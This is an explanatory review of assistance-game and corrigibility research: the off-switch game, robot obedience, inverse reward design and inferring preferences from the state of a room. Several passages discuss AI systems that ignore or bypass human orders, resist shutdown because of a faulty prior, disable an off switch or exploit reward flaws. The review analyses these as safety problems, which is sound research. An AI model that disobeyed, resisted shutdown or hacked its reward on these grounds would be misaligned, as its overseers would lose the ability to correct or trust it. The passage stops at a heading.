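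When β = 0.1, the person allows an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and one worth 30 about 95% of the time. With μ = 10 and σ = 30, the robot gains about 6 by waiting. If σ is 5 instead, the action is almost certainly good by the robot's estimate, and waiting loses about 2.3. When μ is 0, acting and switching off have the same expected value, so waiting is best however noisy her choices are.

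The paper's example of a confident robot and an unreliable human is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the car to offer the toddler an off switch if the car's confidence is justified, but the formula gives the same result when that confidence is misplaced.

"The Off-Switch Game" includes a small simulation of how uncertain designers should make a robot. The robot serves a population of customers and receives a noisy signal of what each one wants. It was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Adding more uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

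Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, objected that it is often unnatural to assume that beliefs are normally distributed and people are noisily rational. They instead treated a person who errs as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite goal. Their analysis needs only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the probability that the human chooses correctly in each case.

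In the example, suppose the human wrongly stops good actions with probability x and wrongly allows bad ones with probability y. Waiting for her decision is then worth 18 × (1 − x) − 8y, while acting at once is worth 10. If she is overcautious and never allows a bad action (y = 0), waiting is worse than acting at once only when x exceeds 44%. If she is too permissive, waiting is still worth at least 10, even when she allows everything (x = 0, y = 1), so this robot never has a reason to bypass her.

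Wängberg and colleagues' formula is exact if the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the action is good or bad, but they go too far in presenting its five numbers as sufficient for any belief and any pattern of irrationality. A noisily rational person makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake, so averaging her chance of a mistake over all good actions, or all bad ones, makes waiting look less valuable than it is.

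### When inference beats obedience

People usually tell a robot more than "yes" or "stop". *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that receives an order from a person at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot can learn the reward function only from these orders. To keep the mathematics simple, each step is a new situation that the robot's earlier actions do not affect.

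"Should Robots be Obedient?" compares a blindly obedient robot, which always follows the order, with one that estimates the reward function from all the orders so far and does whatever is best under that estimate. The paper measures the second robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, the extra reward it earns on average compared with obeying.

In the example of the flat with the white rug, a robot could do better by sometimes disobeying. An owner with β = 1 would send the robot across the rug 27% of the time, so an obedient robot would average 8.73 per trip. A robot that has worked out what she prefers would disobey those orders, take the laundry route every time and get 9.

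The best robot again plans with the average of the reward functions it considers possible. Milli and colleagues proved that its advantage is never negative, because following the order is always one of its options and it departs from the order only when it expects to do better. The best robot always obeys if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise its advantage gradually approaches the largest possible value, at which point the robot follows only optimal orders. The less rational the human is, the larger the eventual advantage, but the robot also learns more slowly because her orders are noisier evidence.

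The authors then considered a simpler robot that ignores any prior belief and uses the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the reward function that makes the orders so far most probable. This robot follows the human's first order whenever any reward function could make that order the best one, so no other robot that acts on an estimate is more obedient at the start. It also behaves the same way if it has the wrong value of β. The human's choices depend only on β times the rewards, so a wrong β rescales the estimated rewards without changing the ranking of actions. The Bayesian robot in the flat lacked this protection because its prior fixed the scale of the rewards.

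### Missing features and extra ones

These guarantees assume that the robot knows which features the human might care about. Suppose the route through the laundry is slightly longer than the one across the rug, and the robot's model includes distance but not rugs. It has learned from her other orders that she likes short routes. When she sends it through the laundry, it takes the order for a mistake and crosses the rug instead.

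Milli and colleagues studied this in a small simulation with no human participants. At each step the robot had 10 possible actions, each with 10 features. The program drew the features and the weights the simulated human gave them at random from normal distributions. The simulated human was noisily rational, and the robot estimated the human's weights by maximum likelihood. When the robot had the correct features, it earned more reward than one that always obeyed, and it became less obedient as it learned.

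With features missing from its model, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and its advantage could turn negative, meaning that the owner would have done better with a robot that simply obeyed. With irrelevant features added, the robot was more obedient than with the correct model and still reached the maximum advantage in the end. Extra features allow more possible explanations for an order, so the robot is slower to dismiss it as a mistake. Designers who are unsure what people care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

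The paper also proposed a test for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had been the first. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass. If it fails too often, its model is probably missing something, so it obeys from then on. In the simulation, the test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

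"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err towards obedience. Russell later warned, based on the same result, that if systems perform better when they sometimes disregard instructions, economic pressure will tend to produce such systems.

### A wrong sign in the code

The off-switch theorem and the obedience theorem both assume that the robot interprets the evidence correctly. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) showed what can happen if it doesn't. In one example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the robot value the risky option at 54 when it is really worth −50.

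The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human tells it, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. In 5% of all cases this costs her 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

Adding an off switch makes no difference if the robot decides for itself whether to respond. It has learned from her orders that it is in the second case, but it still calculates a value of 0 for shutting down and 54 for continuing, so it continues. If the programmers instead hard-code it to shut down on command, she can order the safe option, then order a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one. She gets 1 when the robot works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9.

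The earlier theorems do not cover this case because they require correct beliefs about the human's reward, which the faulty robot can never reach. Carey pointed out that an off switch is for situations where other safeguards have failed, so it should not depend on a flawless prior and reward function. He preferred a small module whose code people could verify. The obedience paper's test does not solve the problem either. A robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same will predict every order perfectly and pass the test, but may then choose the bad action every time.

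A hard-coded shutdown command protects people only if the robot has no incentive to avoid situations in which the command works. But if the robot is rewarded for shutting down, it may shut itself down even when it is working properly, and produce nothing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of the assistance game. Its definition of the problem requires that the machine neither block a shutdown nor force one, and that it otherwise do its job well.

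Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models makes accepting shutdown a fixed rule. THE Journal described the draft in September 2026 in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. In the off-switch game, the robot has no such rule and accepts shutdown because it is uncertain what the human wants. A rule does not need a correct prior, but developers still have to make the model follow it. Carey's module would override the rest of the system, whereas a code of conduct has to influence the model through training, and Microsoft had not yet used its draft that way.

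Adam Gleave, who worked on *Active Inverse Reward Design* with other members of the centre, partly defended the game in comments on Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022). He wrote that any method can fail if implemented wrongly, and that, as far as he knew, the CIRL authors never believed they had solved corrigibility under Carey's assumptions. This corrects an exaggerated reading of the theorem, but it does not address Carey's point that a safeguard should still work after a programming error.

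The centre conceded the point in 2020, when Russell called the game a "partial solution" because a machine with a misspecified prior could still resist shutdown. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda that his report lists among the centre's work, cites Carey on the same problem.

### A machine with nothing left to learn

Researchers at MIRI raised a related objection, which they called the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that defers because it is uncertain has less reason to defer as it learns. Once it has learned all it can about what people want, their instructions can no longer change its estimate of what that is. If it can foresee that point, it may already prefer to stay switched on, learn the rest and then act on its own conclusions.

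This possibility doesn't arise in the 2016 game because the robot has only one source of information, the human's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called this an important limitation, since a robot with other sources might prefer to learn from them and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats whether other information is available as a third condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human.

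A machine's independence may do little harm if it ends up with the right answer, but is dangerous if it becomes confident of a wrong one. Gleave gave the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the AI may decide that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes.

Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, debated the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true goal a prior probability of zero. A machine with a broad prior would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He added that if its final goal was slightly wrong but still gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, they would probably be far better off than without its help.

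Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He expected any learning rule people currently know how to write down to settle on something far from human values. In his view, a machine with a perfect rule would never need correcting, but it still would not accept correction. If the programmers left out a line of code, the machine would not let them add it.

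According to Astral Codex Ten, the central question was whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. The theorems cannot answer this because they take the prior as given. They do support Yudkowsky's narrower claim that learning alone does not keep a machine deferential. The earlier table shows that a robot with a narrower range of beliefs tolerates fewer human errors, whether or not those beliefs are correct.

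### Several rounds and the cost of asking

Freedman and Gleave tested the result by relaxing its assumptions one at a time. First they let the game run for 100 rounds. One action is worth −1 and another is worth 1. The robot begins by proposing the bad one, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the first action is bad, but with 99 rounds left, it expects to do better by staying on and proposing the other. Adding a third reply, "wait", solves this case. A rational human can then reject one action without shutting the robot down, so the robot can infer from "off" that nothing else it could do would be worthwhile.

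People also have to judge longer plans in longer games, which leads them to make more mistakes. Asking about one small step at a time makes each judgement easier but takes up more of the person's attention. When questions burden the person, the best robot sometimes acts without asking. Freedman and Gleave did not think this was always bad, since few people would want an assistant that asked permission before picking up every mug. In their examples, robots that failed the strict test usually paused or sought more information, and were unlikely to carry out the action the human had just rejected. They proposed treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, although they had no general bound on how much harm a nearly corrigible machine might do.

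### When the machine knows something the human does not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption while keeping a rational human and a shared payoff. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files from a person's computer. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

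| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the person cannot tell which code it has. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees, and the overall average is 1. If the assistant instead runs old code at once and asks only about new code, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. So the best assistant sometimes acts without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

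Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting is still an optimal strategy if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that the assistant never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that she knows. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the assistant wait less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best assistant always waited when she could see only the first digit of the version number. When she could see the whole number, it waited for only one of the two types of code, and the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send her a limited message can also make it wait less, but if it can tell her everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal again.

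In these examples, the assistant bypasses the person because doing so gives her a higher payoff on average. That is a safety problem if the payoff leaves out something she cares about, and the paper notes that most ways of writing down a payoff cannot express all of a person's preferences. It leaves open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

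## 2017–2019: reward functions and the state of the world as evidence of what people want

In the off-switch game and the obedience study, robots learn what people want from people's orders. Most real systems also have a reward function written in advance, which they treat as final. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed treating it as evidence of what its designer wants. A designer tries a reward function in a few settings and adjusts it until the robot behaves well there. The finished function is therefore good evidence of what she wants in those settings, but weak evidence of what she wants elsewhere.

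"Inverse Reward Design" (2017) gives the example of an engineer called Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep to dirt paths rather than grass where possible. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and targets. She doesn't anticipate lava, so she writes no penalty for it. If the robot later finds lava between itself and the target, and takes her reward function literally, it may drive into it. But a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on all her test maps. The robot therefore has no reason to think that the version she wrote is closer to what she wants.

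### A written reward as evidence

The authors call the function that Alice wrote the proxy reward. They assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour that is good, by her true reward, in the training environment. This is the noisily rational human again, now choosing among reward functions. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of grass squares the robot crosses, and Bayes' rule gives

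P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

- w is one candidate for the true weights, and P(w) is its prior probability.
- w̃ is the set of weights that the designer wrote, and M is the training environment.
- φ̃ is the average total of each feature that the robot collects in M when it follows w̃.
- β measures how good the designer is at choosing proxies.
- Z(w) is the normalising term. It adds up exp(β w·φ) over every proxy she could have written, each with its own φ.

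The normalising term, Z(w), stops a reward function from seeming more likely just because it gives every route a higher score. Suppose β is 1 and one candidate gives every route on the training map 5 points more than another. Its numerator is then e⁵, or about 148, times larger, although both candidates rank the routes identically. Z(w) grows by the same factor, so the two candidates are equally likely.

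Z(w) also makes the formula very hard to compute. In many Bayesian problems the normalising constant is the same for every hypothesis and cancels when we compare them, but here it differs for each w. It is also a sum over every possible proxy, and finding φ for each one means solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One sums over a random sample of proxies. The other uses the normalising term from maximum-entropy IRL, which amounts to having the robot work out how it would behave in training under the proxy, then run ordinary IRL as if it had watched β demonstrations of that behaviour.

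### Planning for the worst case

No route on the training maps crosses lava, so the lava component of φ is zero for every proxy. The lava weight therefore drops out of the numerator and denominator, and if the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot's belief about lava doesn't change.

The robot's behavior then depends on how it plans. Suppose it assigns equal probability to −10, 0 and 10 as the value of a lava square. A short route to the target crosses one such square, and a detour loses 4 points through extra steps. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that plans with the average reward function takes the short route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot draw a sample of reward functions from its belief and choose the route whose lowest value across the sample is highest. The lowest value is −10 for the short route and −4 for the detour, so the robot takes the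 detour.

The result of worst-case planning depends on which outcome counts as zero, which is not true of planning with averages. If one action's value is defined as zero under every reward function, the robot will choose another action only if every sampled function gives it a higher value. Of the several reference points tested in Inverse Reward Design, the best was the average set of features from training, which makes the robot fall back on familiar behaviour. Taking the worst case separately for each square also helped, because a sampled reward function then has to capture the danger of only one terrain. Judging a whole route at once requires a single sample that assigns low reward to all the dangerous terrains.

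The experiments were small simulations with a programmed designer. They measured how often a robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. In the easiest version, the robot had a labelled feature for each terrain, including lava. Another version tested reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in its reward function. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but at test time one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. In both versions, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava substantially less often than robots that took the proxy reward literally.

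Two harder versions removed the labels. The robot saw 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain, and the designer valued target squares at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. Fitting these values directly to the raw numbers, using 1,000 examples, gave results close to those with labels. Every method did much worse with a classifier trained to sort squares into the three known terrains. The classifier had to put lava into one of those three groups and was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for a target.

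Lava was the only unfamiliar terrain in these tests, so any robot that avoided new things would have done well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their robot would also avoid new things that were good, such as a giant pot of gold. Their method also needs a prior that includes a reward function close to the true one. For example, if the robot described terrain by its colour values, probably no weighted sum of those values would match what Alice wants. The model also assumes that designers make random mistakes, but people make systematic ones too, which members of the centre studied separately. Hadfield-Menell's team proposed asking the designer follow-up questions and running studies with people, and members of the centre did both in 2018.

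### Asking the designer more, and asking her less at a time

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, replaced the single finished reward function with a series of questions. In their example, Alice uses an assistant to book flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first tells the assistant to minimise the price, and it picks a $6 flight with a stop. After she adds a penalty for stops, it correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job done. She has forgotten about overnight flights because the assistant is no longer choosing one by mistake.

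Her finished reward function shows only that the $7 flight is best. The active method therefore has her choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops, one leading to an $8 daytime flight and the other to the $6 overnight flight. She wants neither flight, but by choosing the $8 one she reveals that she minds flying overnight. Comparisons among inferior options can add a lot of information. With five candidate reward functions, there are 5 possible answers to which is best, but 120 possible rankings.

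At each step, the algorithm in *Active Inverse Reward Design* asks the designer the question whose answer it expects to reveal most about the true reward. The designer can also answer by adjusting the weight of a single feature while the others stay fixed. In simulations of flight booking and of movement around a ten-by-ten grid, as few as five small questions chosen at random led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and choosing the questions actively improved the results further. But the simulated designer followed the formula that the algorithm assumed. Questions about the training environment also can't reveal the value of a feature that never occurs there, so more of them would not have kept the robot in *Inverse Reward Design* out of the lava. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) later combined such questions with risk-averse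 planning.

The other extension made the designer's task easier. Someone tuning a reward function for several environments often fixes the behaviour in one and spoils it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let her write a separate reward function for each environment. They treated each as independent evidence about one true reward and multiplied the probabilities:

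P(θ | all proxies) ∝ P(θ) × P(θ̃₁ | θ, M₁) × … × P(θ̃ₙ | θ, Mₙ)

"Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer" (2018) compared designing a separate reward function for each environment with designing a single one for all of them. Participants recruited online adjusted the reward weights with sliders. Thirty worked on grid maps and sixty on a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person and a vase. Across the two studies, separate design took 51.4% less time on average, scored 84.6% higher for ease of use and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. On the grid maps, the average rating for ease of use rose from 2.35 to 5.49. Separate design still led to less regret when inverse reward design was also applied to the single reward function, so dividing up the task had a benefit of its own.

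Three follow-up studies, each with 80 participants, used grid maps to test when the method helps. The average reductions were smaller, at 25.7% for time and 43.6% for regret. The advantage was clearest when each map contained three or four of the five relevant features. When every map contained all five, the two methods performed about equally, because participants had to balance all the features at once with either method. The time saving was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine.

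Ratner and colleagues showed participants the desired path and asked them to reproduce it, so participants did not have to decide what they wanted. The results are good evidence that separate reward functions are easier to tune, but they do not show whether people would remember to include everything they care about, which was Alice's problem with the lava.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

People also leave evidence of their preferences without meaning to. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Alice tells it to go to the far door and forgets to mention the vase. But she has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. Someone who did not care about the vase would probably have knocked it over by now, so the robot can infer that Alice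 cares about it. The robot learns much less about whether she minds people walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

Such evidence can be strong, as the flat with the white rug shows. Suppose the owner has made ten trips from the hall to the kitchen, every crossing leaves a mark on the rug, and a new robot finds the rug clean. If the rug matters to her (a penalty of 1, with β = 1), the chance that she went through the laundry all ten times is 0.73¹⁰, or about 4.4%. If it does not matter, the chance is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. A robot that saw none of the trips and began with even odds should be 98% confident that the rug matters.

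Now suppose there is one mark. The robot can't tell which trip left it, so it has to add up the probabilities of ten possible histories. They come to about 16% if the rug matters and 1% if it doesn't, which makes the robot 94% confident. In general,

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(τ | θ)

where s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the world, θ is a candidate set of weights, and the sum covers every history τ that ends in s₀. Listing the histories soon becomes impossible, so the algorithm of Shah and colleagues, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, adds them up step by step through time and gradually adjusts θ to make the observed state more probable, while also taking account of a prior. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of the inferred reward and the one that Alice specified.

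"Preferences Implicit in the State of the World" tested its method in small grid worlds designed for the paper to show the method's properties. It compared a robot using the method with one that followed the specified reward literally, one that was also penalised for any change to the features of the starting state, and one that used relative reachability, an existing penalty for making states harder to reach.

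| Test | Literal reward | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| Avoid a moving toy train | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Collect apples without an instruction | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Keep the train running, when told to | passes | passes if the penalty is small | passes if the penalty is small | passes |
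| Keep the train running, when not told to | fails | fails | fails | passes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's path | fails | passes | passes | fails |

The robot that penalised any change immediately broke the toy train to stop it from changing position. In the apple test, where the specified reward was zero everywhere, the inferring robot saw two apples in a basket, concluded that Alice wanted apples there, and picked more. Keeping the train running requires using up a battery, which both penalties discourage. The inferring robot, however, saw that one battery was gone and the train was still running. It could not tell whether Alice liked a working train or disliked batteries, but either explanation led it to the right action.

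The method failed with the distant vase only when the robot knew exactly where Alice had started. She would never have gone near the vase from there, so the robot could learn nothing about her preferences from finding it intact. When the robot considered every starting position equally likely, some of her possible paths went past the vase, so finding it intact was informative and the robot avoided it.

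The method also depends on how long the robot thinks Alice has been there. A robot that found the clean rug would be 59% confident that the rug matters if it assumed she had made only one trip, and 98% confident if it assumed ten. In the experiments, assuming too short a time left the robot unsure what Alice wanted. Assuming too long a time did little harm to its inferences about what to avoid but made it worse at inferring tasks. For example, if the robot assumes that Alice collected only two apples in 100 steps, it infers that she didn't want them much.

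Some preferences leave no trace because people did nothing to satisfy them. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which people want but did not put there. The inferred reward also tends to favour leaving things as they are, which can conflict with a new instruction. A robot that infers tasks may carry one out instead of the task it was given. The 2019 algorithm also required a description of how the world works and which features might matter. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced this description with neural networks that learned the features and simulated human actions backwards in time. In MuJoCo, a physics simulator, their algorithm reproduced a skill from a single state of a simulated body performing it.

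*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), which the centre helped fund, limits side effects without inferring anything about people. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot a set of extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them. For each action it subtracts λ × Σ|Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)| / scale from the reward, where Qᵢ is the value the robot could still achieve under extra goal i and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase, for example, affects every goal that involves vases. Random goals worked surprisingly well, and five were enough in one test. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which discourages the robot from disabling its off switch to stay able to pursue the goals. A version that planned ahead passed all five grid-world tests, while relative reachability passed three, but a version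 that learned by trial and error still disabled the switch. Unlike inference from the state of the world, the method does not need the true reward to be a weighted sum of known features. Shah and colleagues objected that penalties of this kind also discourage irreversible changes that people want. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the penalty to other ways of scoring actions and adjusts λ during use, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

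### One formula for many kinds of evidence

By 2020, researchers had separate methods for learning from demonstrations, comparisons, proxy rewards, off switches and the state of a room. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan treated all of these as choices by a noisily rational person. To use their formula, we have to specify the set of options C that she chose from and a grounding function ψ, which translates each option into robot behaviour that a reward function can evaluate. When each option corresponds to one course of behaviour, the probability that she chooses option c is

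P(c | r, C) ∝ exp(β × r(ψ(c)))

| Evidence | Options the person had | What the robot compares |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison | the two routes shown to her | those two routes |
| A proxy reward | the reward functions she could have written | the behaviour each produces in training |
| An off switch | pressing it or doing nothing | stopping where it is or carrying on |
| An instruction | the instructions she could have given | the behaviours that fit each one |
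| The state of a room | the states the room could be in | the histories that lead to each one |

The meaning of a piece of evidence can depend on what else the person could have chosen. A robot that stands still has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would have told it to. When a person switches the robot off, it also learns to avoid whatever it was about to do, even after it is switched back on. If the pieces of evidence are independent given the true reward, the robot can combine them by multiplying their probabilities. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. In experiments, demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons later, once the robot needed only to refine its estimate.

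The existing methods do not all fit this formula exactly. Shah and colleagues add up the probabilities of possible histories, whereas the 2020 version averages the rewards of those histories before applying the exponential, and the results generally differ. People also do not literally choose the state of a room from a list, and a robot that assumes the wrong set of options may draw the wrong conclusion. Jeon, Milli and Dragan warned that a robot with a wrong model of the person could infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

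A similar view of instructions appears in the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (29 October 2026) that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation, and that they should do this while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. The revision also covers how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the revision philosophically similar to the previous version.

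The resemblance to inverse reward design does not show that OpenAI took the idea from the centre. The two also give instructions different degrees of authority. The Model Spec's chain of command determines which instructions apply when they conflict. In inverse reward design, a written reward function has no authority of its own, and the robot may depart from it whenever its beliefs about the true reward favour another action.

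## 2017–2019: solving the cooperative game and testing it with people

In inverse reward design, the designer's only role is to write a reward function, whereas in a CIRL game the human acts alongside the robot. This is closer to how people would use a household robot, but it is much harder to compute. The 2016 method could solve only very small games, and it assumed that the human was perfectly rational and had agreed on a joint plan with the robot beforehand. Between 2017 and 2019, the centre's members worked on both limitations, and in one case they tested the result with people.

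### Actions as lessons

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, took their model of the human from psychology. Griffiths, a co-author, had helped develop a theory of teaching in which a teacher picks examples to shift a learner's beliefs, and the learner knows that the teacher picked them for that reason. People interpret speech similarly. If someone says that some of the guests have arrived, we conclude that others have not, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all". Fisac and colleagues call a human pedagogic if she chooses her actions partly to inform the robot, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets her actions with that in mind. The human in their model teaches only as far as a better-informed robot will help her get the meal she wants.

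She is noisily rational, but the value of her actions now depends on what the robot believes:

P(a_H | s, b, a_R, θ) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Here b is the robot's belief about what she wants, and Q is the total reward the two can expect after these actions. She sees the robot's action a_R before she chooses her own. The robot uses the same formula in Bayes' rule to update b. This is circular, since Q depends on how the robot will update its belief and the update depends on Q. The algorithm therefore finds a Q and an update rule that are consistent with each other, one step at a time, working backwards from the end of the task.

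The test was a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. Soup needs puréed tomatoes, toast and no spinach, while salad needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toast. The human and the robot can both chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast. In one example, the human wants soup, but the robot initially believes she wants salad. On her second turn she does nothing. A robot using ordinary IRL assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, so it keeps making salad. Given the same inaction, the pragmatic robot reasons that she would have added spinach if she wanted salad, so it switches to soup.

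With four possible recipes, the pair's chance of cooking the right one was:

| Method | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | Perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The human player was simulated and followed exactly the formula that the robot assumed, so the 97% reflects what two players gain from a convention they already share. The psychological evidence for the formula came from people teaching other people.

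Fisac and Elle Lazarski give a simpler example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*. A human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each place one more. One target shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. The robot thinks there is a 20% chance that the first shape is the target. The human wants that shape, so she puts her block at the side.

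A robot that takes her action literally assumes that anyone who wanted the first shape would have to do this, and that someone who wanted the second would do it half the time. The probability it assigns to the first shape rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, so it puts its own block on top. If she had put hers on top, it would have put its block at the side. She gets the wrong shape either way, so being more rational would not help her.

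The pragmatic robot infers that a block at the side means the first shape. Someone who wanted the second shape would do better to start on top, because that would make the goal clear even to a literal-minded robot. In this game, the person can get either shape regardless of the robot's initial beliefs. Lazarski and Fisac argue that pragmatic interpretation makes a robot more responsive to people even if its model of them is inaccurate. Others at the centre had worried about what happens when the person is not teaching.

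### A cheaper way to plan

The coordinator in the 2016 reduction has to search all the human's possible decision rules, and the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of recipes. Malik and colleagues realised that this search is unnecessary, because the human knows θ.

The algorithm plans backwards from the end of the game. At each step, it already has a candidate plan for how the robot would respond to each of the human's possible actions. Given those responses, what she would do if she wanted soup doesn't affect the outcome when she wants a sandwich, so the algorithm can find her best action for each recipe separately. With ten recipes and four possible actions, this takes 40 evaluations, while searching through every rule that assigns an action to each recipe would take 4¹⁰, or about a million.

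The new update is

α(s) = R(s) + γ × max Σ T(s, a_H, a_R, s′) × α′(s′)

where the maximum is over the human's actions a_H and the sum is over the next states s′. The state s includes θ, α(s) is the value of a robot plan in that state, and α′ is the value of the follow-up plan for the action she takes. An ordinary POMDP update has no maximum, because the environment does not choose what to do.

Malik and colleagues proved that this update still finds the best plan and cuts the time and memory for each step by a factor of |A_H|^|Θ|. The update also works for a noisily rational human if a Boltzmann-weighted average replaces the maximum. More generally, it works for any human whose choices depend only on her Q-values. They also built the update into two approximate planning algorithms, and proved that the error of one is bounded and that the other eventually converges.

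They timed the exact version in a kitchen with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Original update | New update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

The new method was about 60 times faster than the original with two recipes and 3,500 times faster with three. With a third ingredient, the original had not finished after two hours, while the new method took five seconds. One of the games the new method solved had about 10¹⁰ states. But all the games had only a handful of possible goals, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* still describes the calculation as too slow for a robot to do while it works.

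After solving larger games, Malik and colleagues could look at how the best players behave. In the game where the human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, the robot begins with meat, which both recipes need. The human then prepares tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing wastes a turn, but preparing bread would have been ambiguous, and the robot can infer that she wants a sandwich because she would have prepared tomatoes for soup.

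Another simulation varied both the human's behaviour and the robot's model of her. When the simulated human taught, the pair made the right recipe more than 90% of the time. When she did not, they succeeded about 70% of the time if she was rational and 40% if she was noisily rational. The robot's assumptions mattered less. Robots that expected teaching succeeded 77% of the time on average, compared with 76% for a robot that expected a rational human who was not teaching. Most of the benefit in this simulation came from the human's behaviour, so the benefit in practice would depend largely on whether real people teach.

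### Twelve people and two robots

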